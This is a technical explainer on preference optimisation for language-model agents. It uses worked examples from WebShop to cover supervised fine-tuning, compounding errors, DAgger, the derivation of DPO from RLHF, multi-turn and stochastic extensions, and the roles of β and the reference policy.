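# Preference optimisation for language-model agents after supervised fine-tuning

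## Agents, demonstrations and what imitation leaves out

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between two behaviours in the same situation, making the one marked as better more likely relative to the other. Researchers first developed the method for single replies, such as a chatbot's answer to one question, and later extended it to agents, which are language models that act over several turns and read the result of each action before choosing the next. With agents, it usually follows a stage of imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce records of successful work. Imitation teaches the model much of what it needs, and comparisons are added to teach what imitation leaves out.

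### A purchase in four steps

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a mock online shop with 1.18 million products from Amazon, in which an agent must buy something that fits a written request. One request is for black-and-blue sneakers with puffy soles that are good in the rain and cost less than 90 dollars. An agent might search for "waterproof sneaker soft sole", get a page of results, and click on a product's title to open its page. It might then click the option "black and blue", which returns the page with that colour selected, and click "Buy", which ends the task.

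Everything the agent does here is an action, and the text the site sends back is an observation. An action and its observation make up a step. The trajectory is the instruction, actions and observations in order. Many agents write reasoning before each command, and *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) follows the common practice of counting that reasoning as part of the action.

The state is the situation in which the agent chooses an action. Yao and colleagues call each web page a state, which is natural for a website. For a language model, it is more useful to define the state as the whole history so far, because the model takes all of it as input before writing the next action. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) defines it that way. A clumsy search therefore stays in the state after the agent leaves the results page, and can still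 influence its later actions.

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state, written π(a | s). On the sneaker page, a policy might give 0.8 to choosing the colour, 0.1 to opening the product description and 0.1 to buying at once. The probability of a whole trajectory τ, given an instruction u, is the product of the probabilities of its actions:

π(τ | u) = π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ)

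If the four actions of the purchase have probabilities 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the trajectory has probability 0.144, the product of these. Strictly, the probability of this exact record also depends on how likely the site was to return those pages, but the formula leaves that out because it does not depend on the model.

When the task ends, the environment returns a reward, which is a numerical score for the attempt. In WebShop, the reward is the share of requirements that the purchase meets, multiplied by a factor that is lower if the product is the wrong type. The sneaker request has four requirements: two attributes (waterproof and soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit. The right shoe earns 1 in the right colour and 0.75 in the wrong one.

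### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration is a successful trajectory for a model to imitate. People recorded more than 1,600 trajectories for WebShop. For *ScienceWorld*, a simulation of school science experiments, Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022) wrote 30 programs that solve each task in one standard way. The program for boiling water, for example, always uses a stove, although the simulator also allows a campfire. The demonstrator is often a stronger model. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) used attempts by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at fixing software bugs.

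Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model so that it gives the demonstrated actions a higher probability. In practice the trainer joins the instruction, actions and observations into one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) t₁, t₂, and so on. The loss for one demonstration is

L = − Σ log π(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁), with the sum running only over tokens that belong to actions.

An action's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so this sum is simply the negative logarithm of the trajectory's probability. For the sneaker purchase it comes to −ln 0.144, or about 1.94, and it falls towards zero as the model becomes more certain of each demonstrated action. (The main equation in Song and colleagues' paper omits the logarithm, but the quantity they go on to compute includes it.)

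Leaving the observation tokens out of the loss is called masking. The environment produces those tokens, so the agent never has to generate them. Without masking, much of the training would go into predicting the contents of web pages, which are often far longer than the actions. The observations stay in the model's input, because each action token is predicted from all the text before it.

Loss masking can exclude anything else that trainers do not want the model to copy. Lauffer and colleagues produced trajectories that a weaker model began and a stronger one finished, and masked the weaker model's turns. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way resolved 40.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues where unit tests check the agent's fix. With the weaker model's turns left in the loss, it resolved 31.8%, hardly more than the 31.2% it resolved before this training.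 A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such difference on a smaller test set.

Imitation of this kind can greatly improve an agent's performance. In Song and colleagues' experiments, it raised the average WebShop reward of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model, from 17.9 to 63.1 on a scale of 100. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's software fixes. The model learned to finish tasks, but most of the fixes it submitted were still wrong. The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks on which it submitted a fix rose from 52.1% to 97.6%, while the share it resolved rose from 11.2% to 22.9%.

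### Missing mistakes and missing states

A demonstration records what the demonstrator did, but not which alternatives would have been bad. SFT does lower the probability of the alternatives, because probabilities add up to one, and the derivation in Chen and Yuille's *Agentic-DPO* (2026) implies that it pushes hardest against those the model currently considers most probable. Their objection that SFT never compares the demonstrated action with the one the model itself would have chosen in the same state is therefore slightly too strong. But SFT does not separate harmful alternatives from harmless ones. Suppose the demonstrator, on the sneaker page, clicks "black and blue". Opening the product description first would have been harmless, while clicking "Buy" before choosing the colour would have lost a quarter of the reward. If the model gives these two actions the same probability, SFT discourages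 them equally.

The other gap is in the states that demonstrations cover. Good demonstrators seldom get into trouble, so their records contain few examples of getting out of it. The usual reference for why this matters is *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), in which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell credit the central bound to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε at each step, measured on the states the demonstrator visits, and the task lasts T steps. The policy has T chances to make its first error. After that, it may be in a state unlike anything in the demonstrations, where its low training error guarantees nothing, and it may get every remaining step wrong, up to T of them. The expected number of mistakes can therefore grow as T²ε, instead of the Tε one might expect.

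At an error rate of 1%, an agent makes at most a quarter of a mistake on average in a five-step purchase, which hardly matters. In a software task of 80 steps, the maximum rises to 64 mistakes. This growth is called compounding errors. These figures are worst cases, and real tasks are often more forgiving, since an agent that opens the wrong product can click back to the search page. But it can't learn to do that from a demonstrator who always opened the right product.

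Lauffer and colleagues looked for the drift directly. They ran two models that had already learned to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, converted the history at each turn into a list of numbers representing its content, and compared the models' histories with Claude's. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, climbed steeply until turn 30 and kept rising, while random subsets of Claude's own trajectories stayed close to one another. The test covered only ten tasks. Differences in wording also accumulate in the history, so some of the rise may reflect harmless variation in style.

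A more telling measurement compares what two policies would do in the same state. The standard tool is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible action, one takes the logarithm of its probability under policy P divided by its probability under policy Q, then averages these logarithms using P's probabilities as weights. Suppose only two actions are possible, and P gives them 0.9 and 0.1 while Q gives them 0.5 each. The divergence of P from Q is

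0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. The order matters: with P and Q exchanged, the answer is about 0.51.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, show that SFT amounts to minimising the KL divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the model's, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. This average excludes states that only the model reaches. Li and colleagues measured the divergence in those states. They let their 4-billion-parameter model attempt 100 software tasks and compared its choices along the way with its teacher's, this time with the model as P and the teacher as Q. The divergence fell from roughly 0.27 to 0.10 early in SFT, but further SFT raised it to about 0.126, so the model came to match its teacher less closely in the states it reached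 itself.

Data are on-policy if they come from the policy being trained or a very recent copy of it. All other data, including demonstrations, are off-policy. Collecting on-policy data means running the current model in the environment until the task ends, which is called a rollout. These data go stale because each update to the model makes its earlier attempts a little less representative of what it would do now.

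Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). The model acts, the expert gives the action it would have taken in each state the model reached, and these answers are added to the training data. The model is then retrained on the larger dataset, so the examples come to cover the states that the model's own errors lead to.

DAgger works for language-model agents too. Li and colleagues used a version in which the teacher also takes some of the turns, fewer as training goes on. Their 4-billion-parameter model resolved 27.3% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, against 22.9% with SFT, and their 8-billion-parameter model resolved 29.8%, against 23.4%. The divergence from the teacher stayed near 0.10 instead of rising again. This is good evidence that states missing from the demonstrations account for part of what SFT fails to teach. But DAgger needs an expert who can answer questions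 throughout training, which old recordings cannot provide. It is also still a form of imitation, so the model learns what the expert would have done in its place but gets no signal about how bad its own choice was.

### The test environments

Most controlled experiments on preference optimisation for agents use small open models on simulated or recorded tasks, and a few benchmarks recur. WebShop, the shop described above, has 12,087 written requests. ScienceWorld has 30 kinds of elementary science task in a text simulation and scores attempts from 0 to 1, with partial credit for subgoals. In ALFWorld, by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), the agent does household chores through text commands, such as heating a potato and putting it on the counter. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, and there are separate tests for rooms like those in training and for new ones.

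The other four involve tools or the real web. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) puts the agent in the role of a customer-service worker who talks to a simulated customer and follows a written company policy. The agent succeeds only if the final database is correct and the customer has received the necessary information. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent can use a large collection of online services, with stored and simulated responses replacing live services that keep breaking. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,350 tasks that people carried out on 137 real websites, and the agent must choose the next action on saved copies of the pages. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 factual questions that require reasoning, web browsing and other tools.

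These environments differ in how far they can expose compounding errors. A WebShop purchase takes about five steps, and a ScienceWorld experiment takes about fourteen. In Mind2Web, the saved pages follow the path a person took, so a wrong answer at one step does not change the next page, and a method can do well without learning to recover from mistakes.

### From examples to comparisons

Preference optimisation starts from the model that SFT has produced and trains it on comparisons between better and worse behaviour, which demonstrations lack. On the sneaker page, a pair might rank clicking "black and blue" above clicking "Buy", which the model would have clicked. A pair might also rank a whole successful purchase above a failed attempt at the same request, which makes use of a failure that SFT would have discarded. Training raises the probability of the better behaviour relative to the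 worse. The usual loss, direct preference optimisation (DPO), grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback and measures both probabilities against a frozen copy of the model, called the reference policy.

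## How a loss on preference pairs relates to reinforcement learning from human feedback

DPO shortens an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF converts human comparisons into a numerical score and then trains the model to earn a high score. DPO trains the model directly on the comparisons. In theory, both produce the same policy under certain conditions, but agent tasks violate some of these conditions more easily than chat does. The derivation shows where each condition enters.

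### The RLHF pipeline

RLHF begins with SFT, which produces a model that can do the task passably. That model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Trainers collect many such comparisons and use them to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer on top that produces the number.

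People who compare answers give no numbers, so fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how rewards lead to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden reward r, and that a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

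where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards make the choice a coin toss. An answer that is 1 point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one that is 3 points ahead wins 95% of the time. If a⁺ is the preferred answer and a⁻ the rejected one, the reward model's loss on the pair is −log σ(r(a⁺) − r(a⁻)), which falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's.

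This formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. DPO depends on this. The formula also excludes circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) adds that the formula is not a reasonable assumption for comparisons pooled from many people, although most of the theory, including the paper's own, adopts it.

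With the reward model in place, the trainer looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(s, a)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here s is the prompt, a is an answer sampled from the policy π, and E is the average over prompts and answers. The reference policy π_ref is usually the frozen SFT model. The KL penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kind on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops them from collapsing into a few high-scoring replies. The coefficient β sets the strength of this penalty.

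Sampling tokens involves discrete choices, so the trainer cannot directly differentiate the score through it and typically uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy generates a batch of answers, and the reward model scores them. From each score, the trainer subtracts β times the log-ratio, the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference policy. Another network, the critic, predicts the score. PPO then raises the probability of choices that led to better scores than predicted and lowers the probability of the others, with a limit on how far one update can go. The updated policy then generates a new batch.

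Reinforcement learning from human feedback works, but it takes a lot of resources. It can require four networks at once (policy, reference, reward model and critic), has several sensitive settings, and needs fresh samples throughout training. A sample is one reply for a chatbot, but for an agent it is a whole rollout, which can involve loading web pages or running test suites.

### From a reward to a loss on pairs

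In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found a way to skip both the reward model and PPO. An example with three possible actions illustrates the method. An agent is on a product page, and the request specifies a shoe size. It can buy now, check the size or search again. To keep the example to a single choice, suppose each action determines the outcome, with rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5 respectively. The reference policy gives the actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β is 0.5.

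The best policy under the RLHF objective doesn't always check the size. Doing so would earn a reward of 1, but its KL divergence from the reference is ln(1/0.3), or about 1.20, and half of that comes off. The total is 0.398, marginally worse than the 0.4 that the reference policy earns by staying as it is. The optimum lies between the two, and it has an exact formula:

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z(s).

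Z(s) is the sum of π_ref(a | s) × exp(r(s, a)/β) over all possible actions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, one can substitute it into the objective and rearrange, which gives

objective = β log Z(s) − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the optimal policy makes the second term zero by matching π* exactly. The numbers for the product page are as follows.

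| Action | Reference | Reward | Reference × exp(r/β) | Optimum | β × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.153 | −0.591 |
| Check the size | 0.3 | 1 | 2.217 | 0.680 | 0.409 |
| Search again | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.544 | 0.167 | −0.091 |

The fourth column sums to Z, about 3.26, so the maximum value of the objective is β log Z, about 0.591. Actions with rewards above this value become more likely, and those with rewards below it become less likely. Searching again therefore becomes slightly less likely, even though its reward is higher than the reference policy's average.

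For a language model the formula is useless as it stands, because Z is a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues' step was to turn it round and express the reward through the optimal policy:

r(s, a) = β log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] + β log Z(s).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two actions' rewards. The unknown term is the same for every action in a given state, so it cancels when both actions in a pair come from that state. In the last column of the table, the value is 0.409 for checking the size and −0.591 for buying now. These differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do.

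What remains is to put the policy being trained, π_θ, in the place of the unknown optimum and fit it to the comparisons. This gives the DPO loss for one pair:

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(a⁺ | s) / π_ref(a⁺ | s)] − β log [π_θ(a⁻ | s) / π_ref(a⁻ | s)] ).

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with the reward replaced by β times the log-ratio of the trained policy's probability for the answer to the reference policy's. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity an implicit reward. They also prove that the substitution loses no generality, provided that the reference policy gives every answer some probability. For any reward function, exactly one reward function of this form predicts the same choices and has the same optimal policy.

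The gradient from each pair pushes the probability of the preferred action up and that of the rejected one down, with a weight equal to the probability that the current implicit rewards assign to the wrong order. At the start all log-ratios are zero, so the weight is 0.5 and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Suppose people compare checking the size with buying now many times and favour checking in 73% of cases, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Once the implicit reward for checking exceeds that for buying by 1, the 73% of pairs that favour checking each have weight 0.27, and the 27% that favour buying each have weight 0.73. The two groups then push equally hard in opposite directions, so the policy stops changing.

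That balance needs some disagreement in the labels. Agent pairs often come from a program that scores the outcome and always ranks a success above a failure. With such labels, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards grows without limit. The theory is usually written in a way that obscures this. For example, *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) assigns a reward of 1 to a correct final answer and 0 to a wrong one. Under Bradley–Terry, this would mean that the correct answer wins only 73% of comparisons, but with an answer checker it wins all of them. The RLHF optimum is then a poor guide to the policy DPO produces, which depends largely on when the trainer stops. The gap between scores also tends to grow in a reward model fitted to such labels, but trainers routinely clip or normalise the scores before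 PPO uses them.

### From one choice to a whole task

An agent makes many choices before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) applies DPO by treating the entire trajectory as a single large action, and derives its loss with one normalising sum over all trajectories. But the agent chooses only its own actions, and the environment supplies the rest of the trajectory, so a step-by-step derivation is more informative. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) gives one for text, where each token is an action and the next state is the text so far plus that token.

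Their derivation uses the value of a state, V*(s). This is the best total the agent can expect from that point on, counting future rewards and subtracting future KL penalties. At the end of the task it is zero. On the product page it is β log Z, or 0.591. Under the optimal policy, every action satisfies

β log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V*(next state) − V*(s).

The log-ratio thus measures how much the action improves the agent's prospects. When one adds up these equations over a whole attempt, the value of each intermediate state appears twice, once with a plus sign as the next state and once with a minus sign as the current one. All of these cancel, leaving

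sum of β × log-ratios = total reward − V*(first state).

Two attempts at the same task start from the same state, so the remaining value cancels within the pair, just as log Z did. The loss has the same form as before, with each log-ratio replaced by the sum of the log-ratios of all actions in the attempt.

We can check this in the shop example by adding a results page before the product page. The agent can open the product or give up for a reward of 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. The value of the results page is then 0.378. Under the optimal policy, opening the product has a scaled log-ratio of 0.213 and checking the size adds 0.409, for a total of 0.622. Giving up has a scaled log-ratio of −0.378. The difference between the two attempts' totals is 1, which equals the true difference in reward, even though one attempt took two steps and the other took one.

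The observations only need to be masked, because their probabilities do not depend on the policy and so cancel in the ratio. Both attempts must run to the end of the task. If a trainer cuts one off early, the value of the state where it stopped remains in the sum, unless running out of steps counts as an ending with its own score.

The agent paper by Shi and colleagues appears to contradict this result. They argue that the normalising term cannot cancel in multi-turn tasks, and they replace the usual KL penalty with one based on how often the policy visits each combination of state and action. Their objection is correct for individual steps, because two attempts pass through different pages and each page has its own normaliser. But when the environment is predictable, the normalisers drop out of the sum over complete attempts from a shared start, so the new loss isn't needed to make them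 cancel, though it may have other merits.

The step-by-step view also suggests that a policy can learn which actions mattered from a single verdict on a whole attempt, since at the optimum each log-ratio reflects that action's own contribution. Rafailov and colleagues looked for signs of this in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to 250,000 dollars and the job to a management position. The implicit rewards dropped at the altered words and stayed much the same elsewhere. This is encouraging, but it rests on a few inspected examples of short text. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* instead describes trajectory-level DPO on agent tasks as coarse supervision that makes it hard to tell which steps caused a failure. The two views are compatible, because the derivation describes the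 optimal policy, and training on a limited number of pairs may end far from it.

### Luck in the environment

The cancellation relied on each action leading to one particular next state. Many environments are not like that: a customer may answer the same question in different ways, and a shop may or may not have an item in stock. The agent then has to choose its action by the average value of the states that could follow. Xiong and colleagues worked through this case and found that an extra term survives:

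total reward = sum of β × log-ratios + V*(first state) + sum of [V*(next state) − average V* of the possible next states].

The last sum measures how much better or worse the observations turned out than the agent could have expected when it acted. This luck generally differs between two attempts at the same task, so the term does not cancel.

Suppose two attempts at the shoe purchase both begin by opening the same product page, and the shoe is in stock half the time. In the first attempt, the shoe is in stock, so the agent buys it and receives a reward of 1. In the second, it has sold out, so the agent searches again and ends with a reward of 0.5. Accepting a substitute offered on the page would have given a reward of 0. The agent made the best choice both times, and the rewards differ only because the shoe was sold out in the second attempt.

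The pair nevertheless marks one attempt as preferred and the other as rejected. Both attempts begin with the same action, so its log-ratio cancels and the loss depends only on the later actions. Training therefore raises the probability of buying when the shoe is in stock and lowers the probability of searching again when it is not. Suppose the reference policy buys an available shoe with probability 0.8 and, when the shoe has sold out, chooses evenly between searching again and the substitute. With β at 0.5, the optimal policy raises the probability of searching again from 0.5 to 0.73. To fit the reward difference in this pair, DPO would have to lower that probability to 0.23 or less, because the probability of buying can rise at most from 0.8 to 1.

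Other pairs counteract this error. If both attempts found the shelf empty, the comparison between searching and accepting the substitute is fair and moves the model in the right direction. The net error in a large dataset depends on how the trainer matched the attempts, but more data with the same mixture of pairs will not remove it, because the RLHF optimum no longer minimises the loss.

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) demonstrated a closely related failure in methods that train a policy to predict the action that preceded a given result. One of their test environments offers a safe action that always earns 1 and two gambles. Of the trajectories that earned exactly 1, a third did so through a gamble whose average return is −2.5. A policy that imitates all of them therefore gambles a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average, and no amount of data corrects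 this. They fixed the problem by grouping trajectories so that the groups carried no information about luck, then using each group's average return. This raised the best score in the game 2048 from 0.57 to 0.81, out of a maximum of 1. DPO uses its data differently, but it makes the same error of judging an action by one outcome that the action only partly determined.

The size of the problem varies with the task. Xiong and colleagues show that, with probability at least 0.9, the luck term is no larger than four times the square root of the summed variances of the next state's value. Random observations that hardly change the agent's prospects, such as a reworded greeting, are therefore harmless. Their application was mathematics with a code interpreter, where the same code gives the same output and the term is zero. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*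 (2025) makes the same assumption about software engineering in its derivation. This mostly holds, with exceptions such as tests that pass only some of the time or programs that depend on a network. The assumption fails for customer-service tasks like those in τ-bench, because a simulated customer can respond differently from one attempt to the next.

For such cases Xiong and colleagues suggest training a network to estimate the value of each state, computing the luck in each attempt and correcting the loss for it. They leave this for future work and concede that it makes direct preference learning harder to distinguish from ordinary reinforcement learning. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) goes further in that direction. Its algorithm estimates how a policy's continuation from each state would fare in a comparison, and updates the policy state by state.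 (Readers who implement the loss from Xiong and colleagues' paper should note that its displayed formulas put the rejected attempt's log-ratio first, which would train the policy in the wrong direction.)

### What DPO shares with RLHF

RLHF and DPO share the objective of reward minus β times KL divergence and the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. They also have the same optimum if the labels follow Bradley–Terry, the pairs are plentiful and cover every relevant behaviour, and the policy can represent any set of probabilities. In multi-step tasks, the environment must also be predictable. Swamy and colleagues prove that, even with limited data, RLHF and DPO return the same solution if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of reward functions and the best-fitting policy is among those the network can represent.

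Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for one more condition, that the RLHF optimum must itself favour the preferred answer in every pair. This condition can fail. If the reference policy on the product page gave "buy now" a probability of 0.9 and "check the size" 0.05, the optimum with the same rewards and β would still favour buying at once by about 2.4 to 1. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO then has a different goal from RLHF, because it seeks an improvement over the reference policy instead of a correct ranking. Their algebra supports a weaker conclusion, that the problem lies in the objective the two methods share. The formula linking rewards to log-ratios holds for any reference policy that gives both answers some probability, and RLHF arrives at the same wrong ranking, as they acknowledge. The problem still matters in practice,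 because a falling DPO loss means that the preferred action's odds against the rejected one have risen relative to the reference policy, but the preferred action may still be the less probable of the two.

### Where the two methods part

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so it cannot represent every set of probabilities, and raising the probability of one text changes that of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which this lowers the average reward. There are three answers, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single adjustable parameter, which can make the first answer more likely only by making the second less likely. Nearly all the pairs compare the first answer with the third. Because the first is better than the third, DPO raises its probability, which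 lowers the probability of the second answer, the best of the three. If the policy starts out uniform and β is 10, the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.97. RLHF with the correct reward would move the parameter the other way.

This happens even with unlimited, accurately labelled data, because DPO optimises for the closest fit to its comparisons, weighted by how often each occurs, whereas RLHF optimises for the best policy among those available. The proof shows that the mix of pairs in a dataset can affect the result even when every label is right. However, a one-parameter model is an extreme case, and the proof does not show how often large networks behave like this.

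DPO's lack of a separate reward model can help or hurt it. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the best policies that RLHF and DPO could reach with unlimited data. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy network cannot represent the ideal policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. DPO does at least as well as RLHF when the policy network is adequate but the reward model is too weak, because DPO doesn't use the reward model. When both the policy network and the reward model are too weak, either method can produce the better policy.

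They also found a case where DPO needs more data even though both networks can represent what they need to learn. Suppose the true reward depends on only k out of d features of an answer. With n samples, DPO's error shrinks no faster than d/n, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity has an error of roughly k log d / n. If 5 features out of 1,000 matter, these are 1,000/n and about 35/n, ignoring constants. Swamy and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why methods that sample during training tend to do better in practice, even though a reward model cannot contain more information than the comparisons it was trained on. For many tasks, recognising a good result is easier than producing one, so the reward model is easier to learn than the policy, and it narrows the search for a policy. This is not true of every agent task. It is easy to check whether a shoe matches a request,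 but a research report can be as hard to judge as to write.

The lack of fresh sampling has more serious consequences, because DPO gets no information about behaviour outside its pairs. If every pair for the product page compares checking the size with buying now, the loss depends only on the ratio of those two actions' probabilities. A policy that divides both optimal probabilities by ten and assigns the remaining 0.917 to "search again" has the same loss as the optimum. Under the RLHF objective, it scores −0.09, far below the untrained reference policy's 0.4. PPO would soon sample "search again", and the reward and the KL penalty would reflect the mistake. DPO limits departures from the reference policy only for actions in the data.

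Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) formalised this observation as a theorem in *The Importance of Online Data*. DPO can guarantee a good policy only if the reference policy, which they assume generated the pairs, gives reasonable probability to everything any policy might do. RLHF needs the reference policy to cover only what policies near it might do. Gaps in the data can still cause errors in RLHF, because its reward model must predict rewards for behaviour that no pair contains. But a bounded reward limits how far these errors can move the policy from the reference, because the KL penalty eventually outweighs them.

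One test of the idea added a KL penalty to DPO and computed it on fresh, unlabelled samples from the current policy. On Reddit summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained this way ended with a divergence of 49 from the reference policy, compared with 69 for plain DPO. Its summaries won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with 44.4% for plain DPO. A 1.4-billion-parameter model showed similar gains. Both models are small and the texts were short. The gaps between the two methods would probably be wider for agents, because the number of possible action sequences grows with every step and the preference pairs cover a smaller share of them.

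### Reinforcement learning or supervised learning

Researchers describe DPO as both supervised learning and reinforcement learning, and both descriptions are accurate. A training run looks like supervised learning because it uses a fixed file of labelled examples and the standard loss for binary classification, and the model never acts in an environment. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) call the method "RL-free", and Swamy and colleagues describe it as a classification problem over trajectories.

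The argument for calling DPO reinforcement learning is that its loss is derived from a reinforcement learning objective and, under ideal conditions, has the same solution. The 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues also interprets the trained model as a Q-function, which in reinforcement learning gives the total future reward expected after each action. When the pairs consist of an agent's own attempts, ranked by how they turned out, the agent also learns from the consequences of its actions, as in reinforcement learning. Yet the same paper states that "DPO does not train a policy to maximize reward". DPO instead fits a reward function to the comparisons, and the trained policy is the optimal one for that reward function.

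DPO's objective is why β and the reference policy matter so much, and its training procedure is why it has the weaknesses of supervised learning, above all dependence on the dataset. In online preference optimisation, the trainer keeps generating new pairs from the current policy. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places this midway between training on fixed pairs and full reinforcement learning. Xiong and colleagues used it to train their mathematics agents. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model that had already gone through SFT rose from 46.1% to 51.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

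Agents probably have more to gain from fresh pairs than chatbots do. The classic argument for letting a learner act is that it sees its own mistakes and learns to recover from them. Swamy and colleagues remark that this argument does not obviously apply to language models, because a model writing a single reply cannot take back what it has written. An agent can often reverse its mistakes, for instance by undoing an edit. A fixed set of pairs includes an earlier policy's mistakes and perhaps its recoveries, but, like SFT demonstrations, it lacks the new states that the agent reaches as training changes its behaviour.

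## What the reference policy does and how to set it

In the DPO loss, the reference policy supplies the denominator in each log-ratio. Training usually starts from this policy, the objective penalises departure from it, and it corrects for how likely each behaviour already was, so that the loss depends on changes in probability rather than on probability itself. In most runs the SFT checkpoint serves all three purposes, but it is mathematically possible to start training from one model and measure against another.

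### Correcting for what was already likely

Suppose that on a product page the SFT model clicks "Buy" with probability 0.6 and opens the returns page with probability 0.006, whatever the request. One customer insists on free returns, so opening the returns page first earns 1 point more reward than buying at once. Another doesn't mention returns, so buying at once earns 1 point more. With β at 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the SFT model's odds of the better action by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4, for each customer. The odds of opening the returns page rather than buying rise from 1:100 to about 1:14 for the first customer, while the odds of buying rise from 100:1 to about 739:1 for the second.

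Without the reference, β times the log-probability alone stands in for the reward. A reward difference of 1 then corresponds to odds of 7.4:1, regardless of where the model started. For the first customer, training would have to raise the odds of the better action 739-fold. For the second, the loss would undo what SFT had taught by lowering the odds of buying from 100:1 to 7.4:1, even though buying is the right choice.

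This matters more for agents than the simple example suggests, because much of a text's probability has nothing to do with how good the text is. If every token has probability 0.8, a 10-token command has a probability of about 0.11, while a 60-token action with some reasoning has a probability of about 0.0000015. The reference policy assigns the longer text the same low probability, so the log-ratio is zero for both texts at the start of training.

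The cost is that the better action can remain the less likely one, as it does at the first customer's odds of 1:14.

### What β controls

For any two actions, the optimum of the shared RLHF and DPO objective satisfies

π*(a | s) / π*(b | s) = [π_ref(a | s) / π_ref(b | s)] × exp((r(s, a) − r(s, b)) / β).

A lower β therefore lets the same difference in reward move the policy further from the reference. In the earlier example, buying now earns 0, checking the size earns 1 and searching again earns 0.5. The optimal policy changes with β as follows.

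| β | Buy now | Check the size | Search again | Average reward | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.395 | 0.205 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.153 | 0.680 | 0.167 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.995 | 0.004 | 1.00 | 1.18 |

At β = 2 the policy barely moves from the reference policy, while at β = 0.1 it checks the size almost every time instead of buying at once, as the reference policy usually does. Whether that is good depends on how reliable the rewards are. If that pair was mislabelled, the policy trained at β = 0.1 makes the wrong choice almost every time.

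Only the ratio of reward to β enters the formula, so multiplying every reward by five has the same effect as dividing β by five. Values of β are hard to compare across papers because reward scales differ and some methods rescale the log-ratios. Song and colleagues used 0.1 for their WebShop agents. Chen and Yuille used 0.008 divided by the square root of the longer action's length in tokens, which gives 0.001 when that action has 64 tokens.

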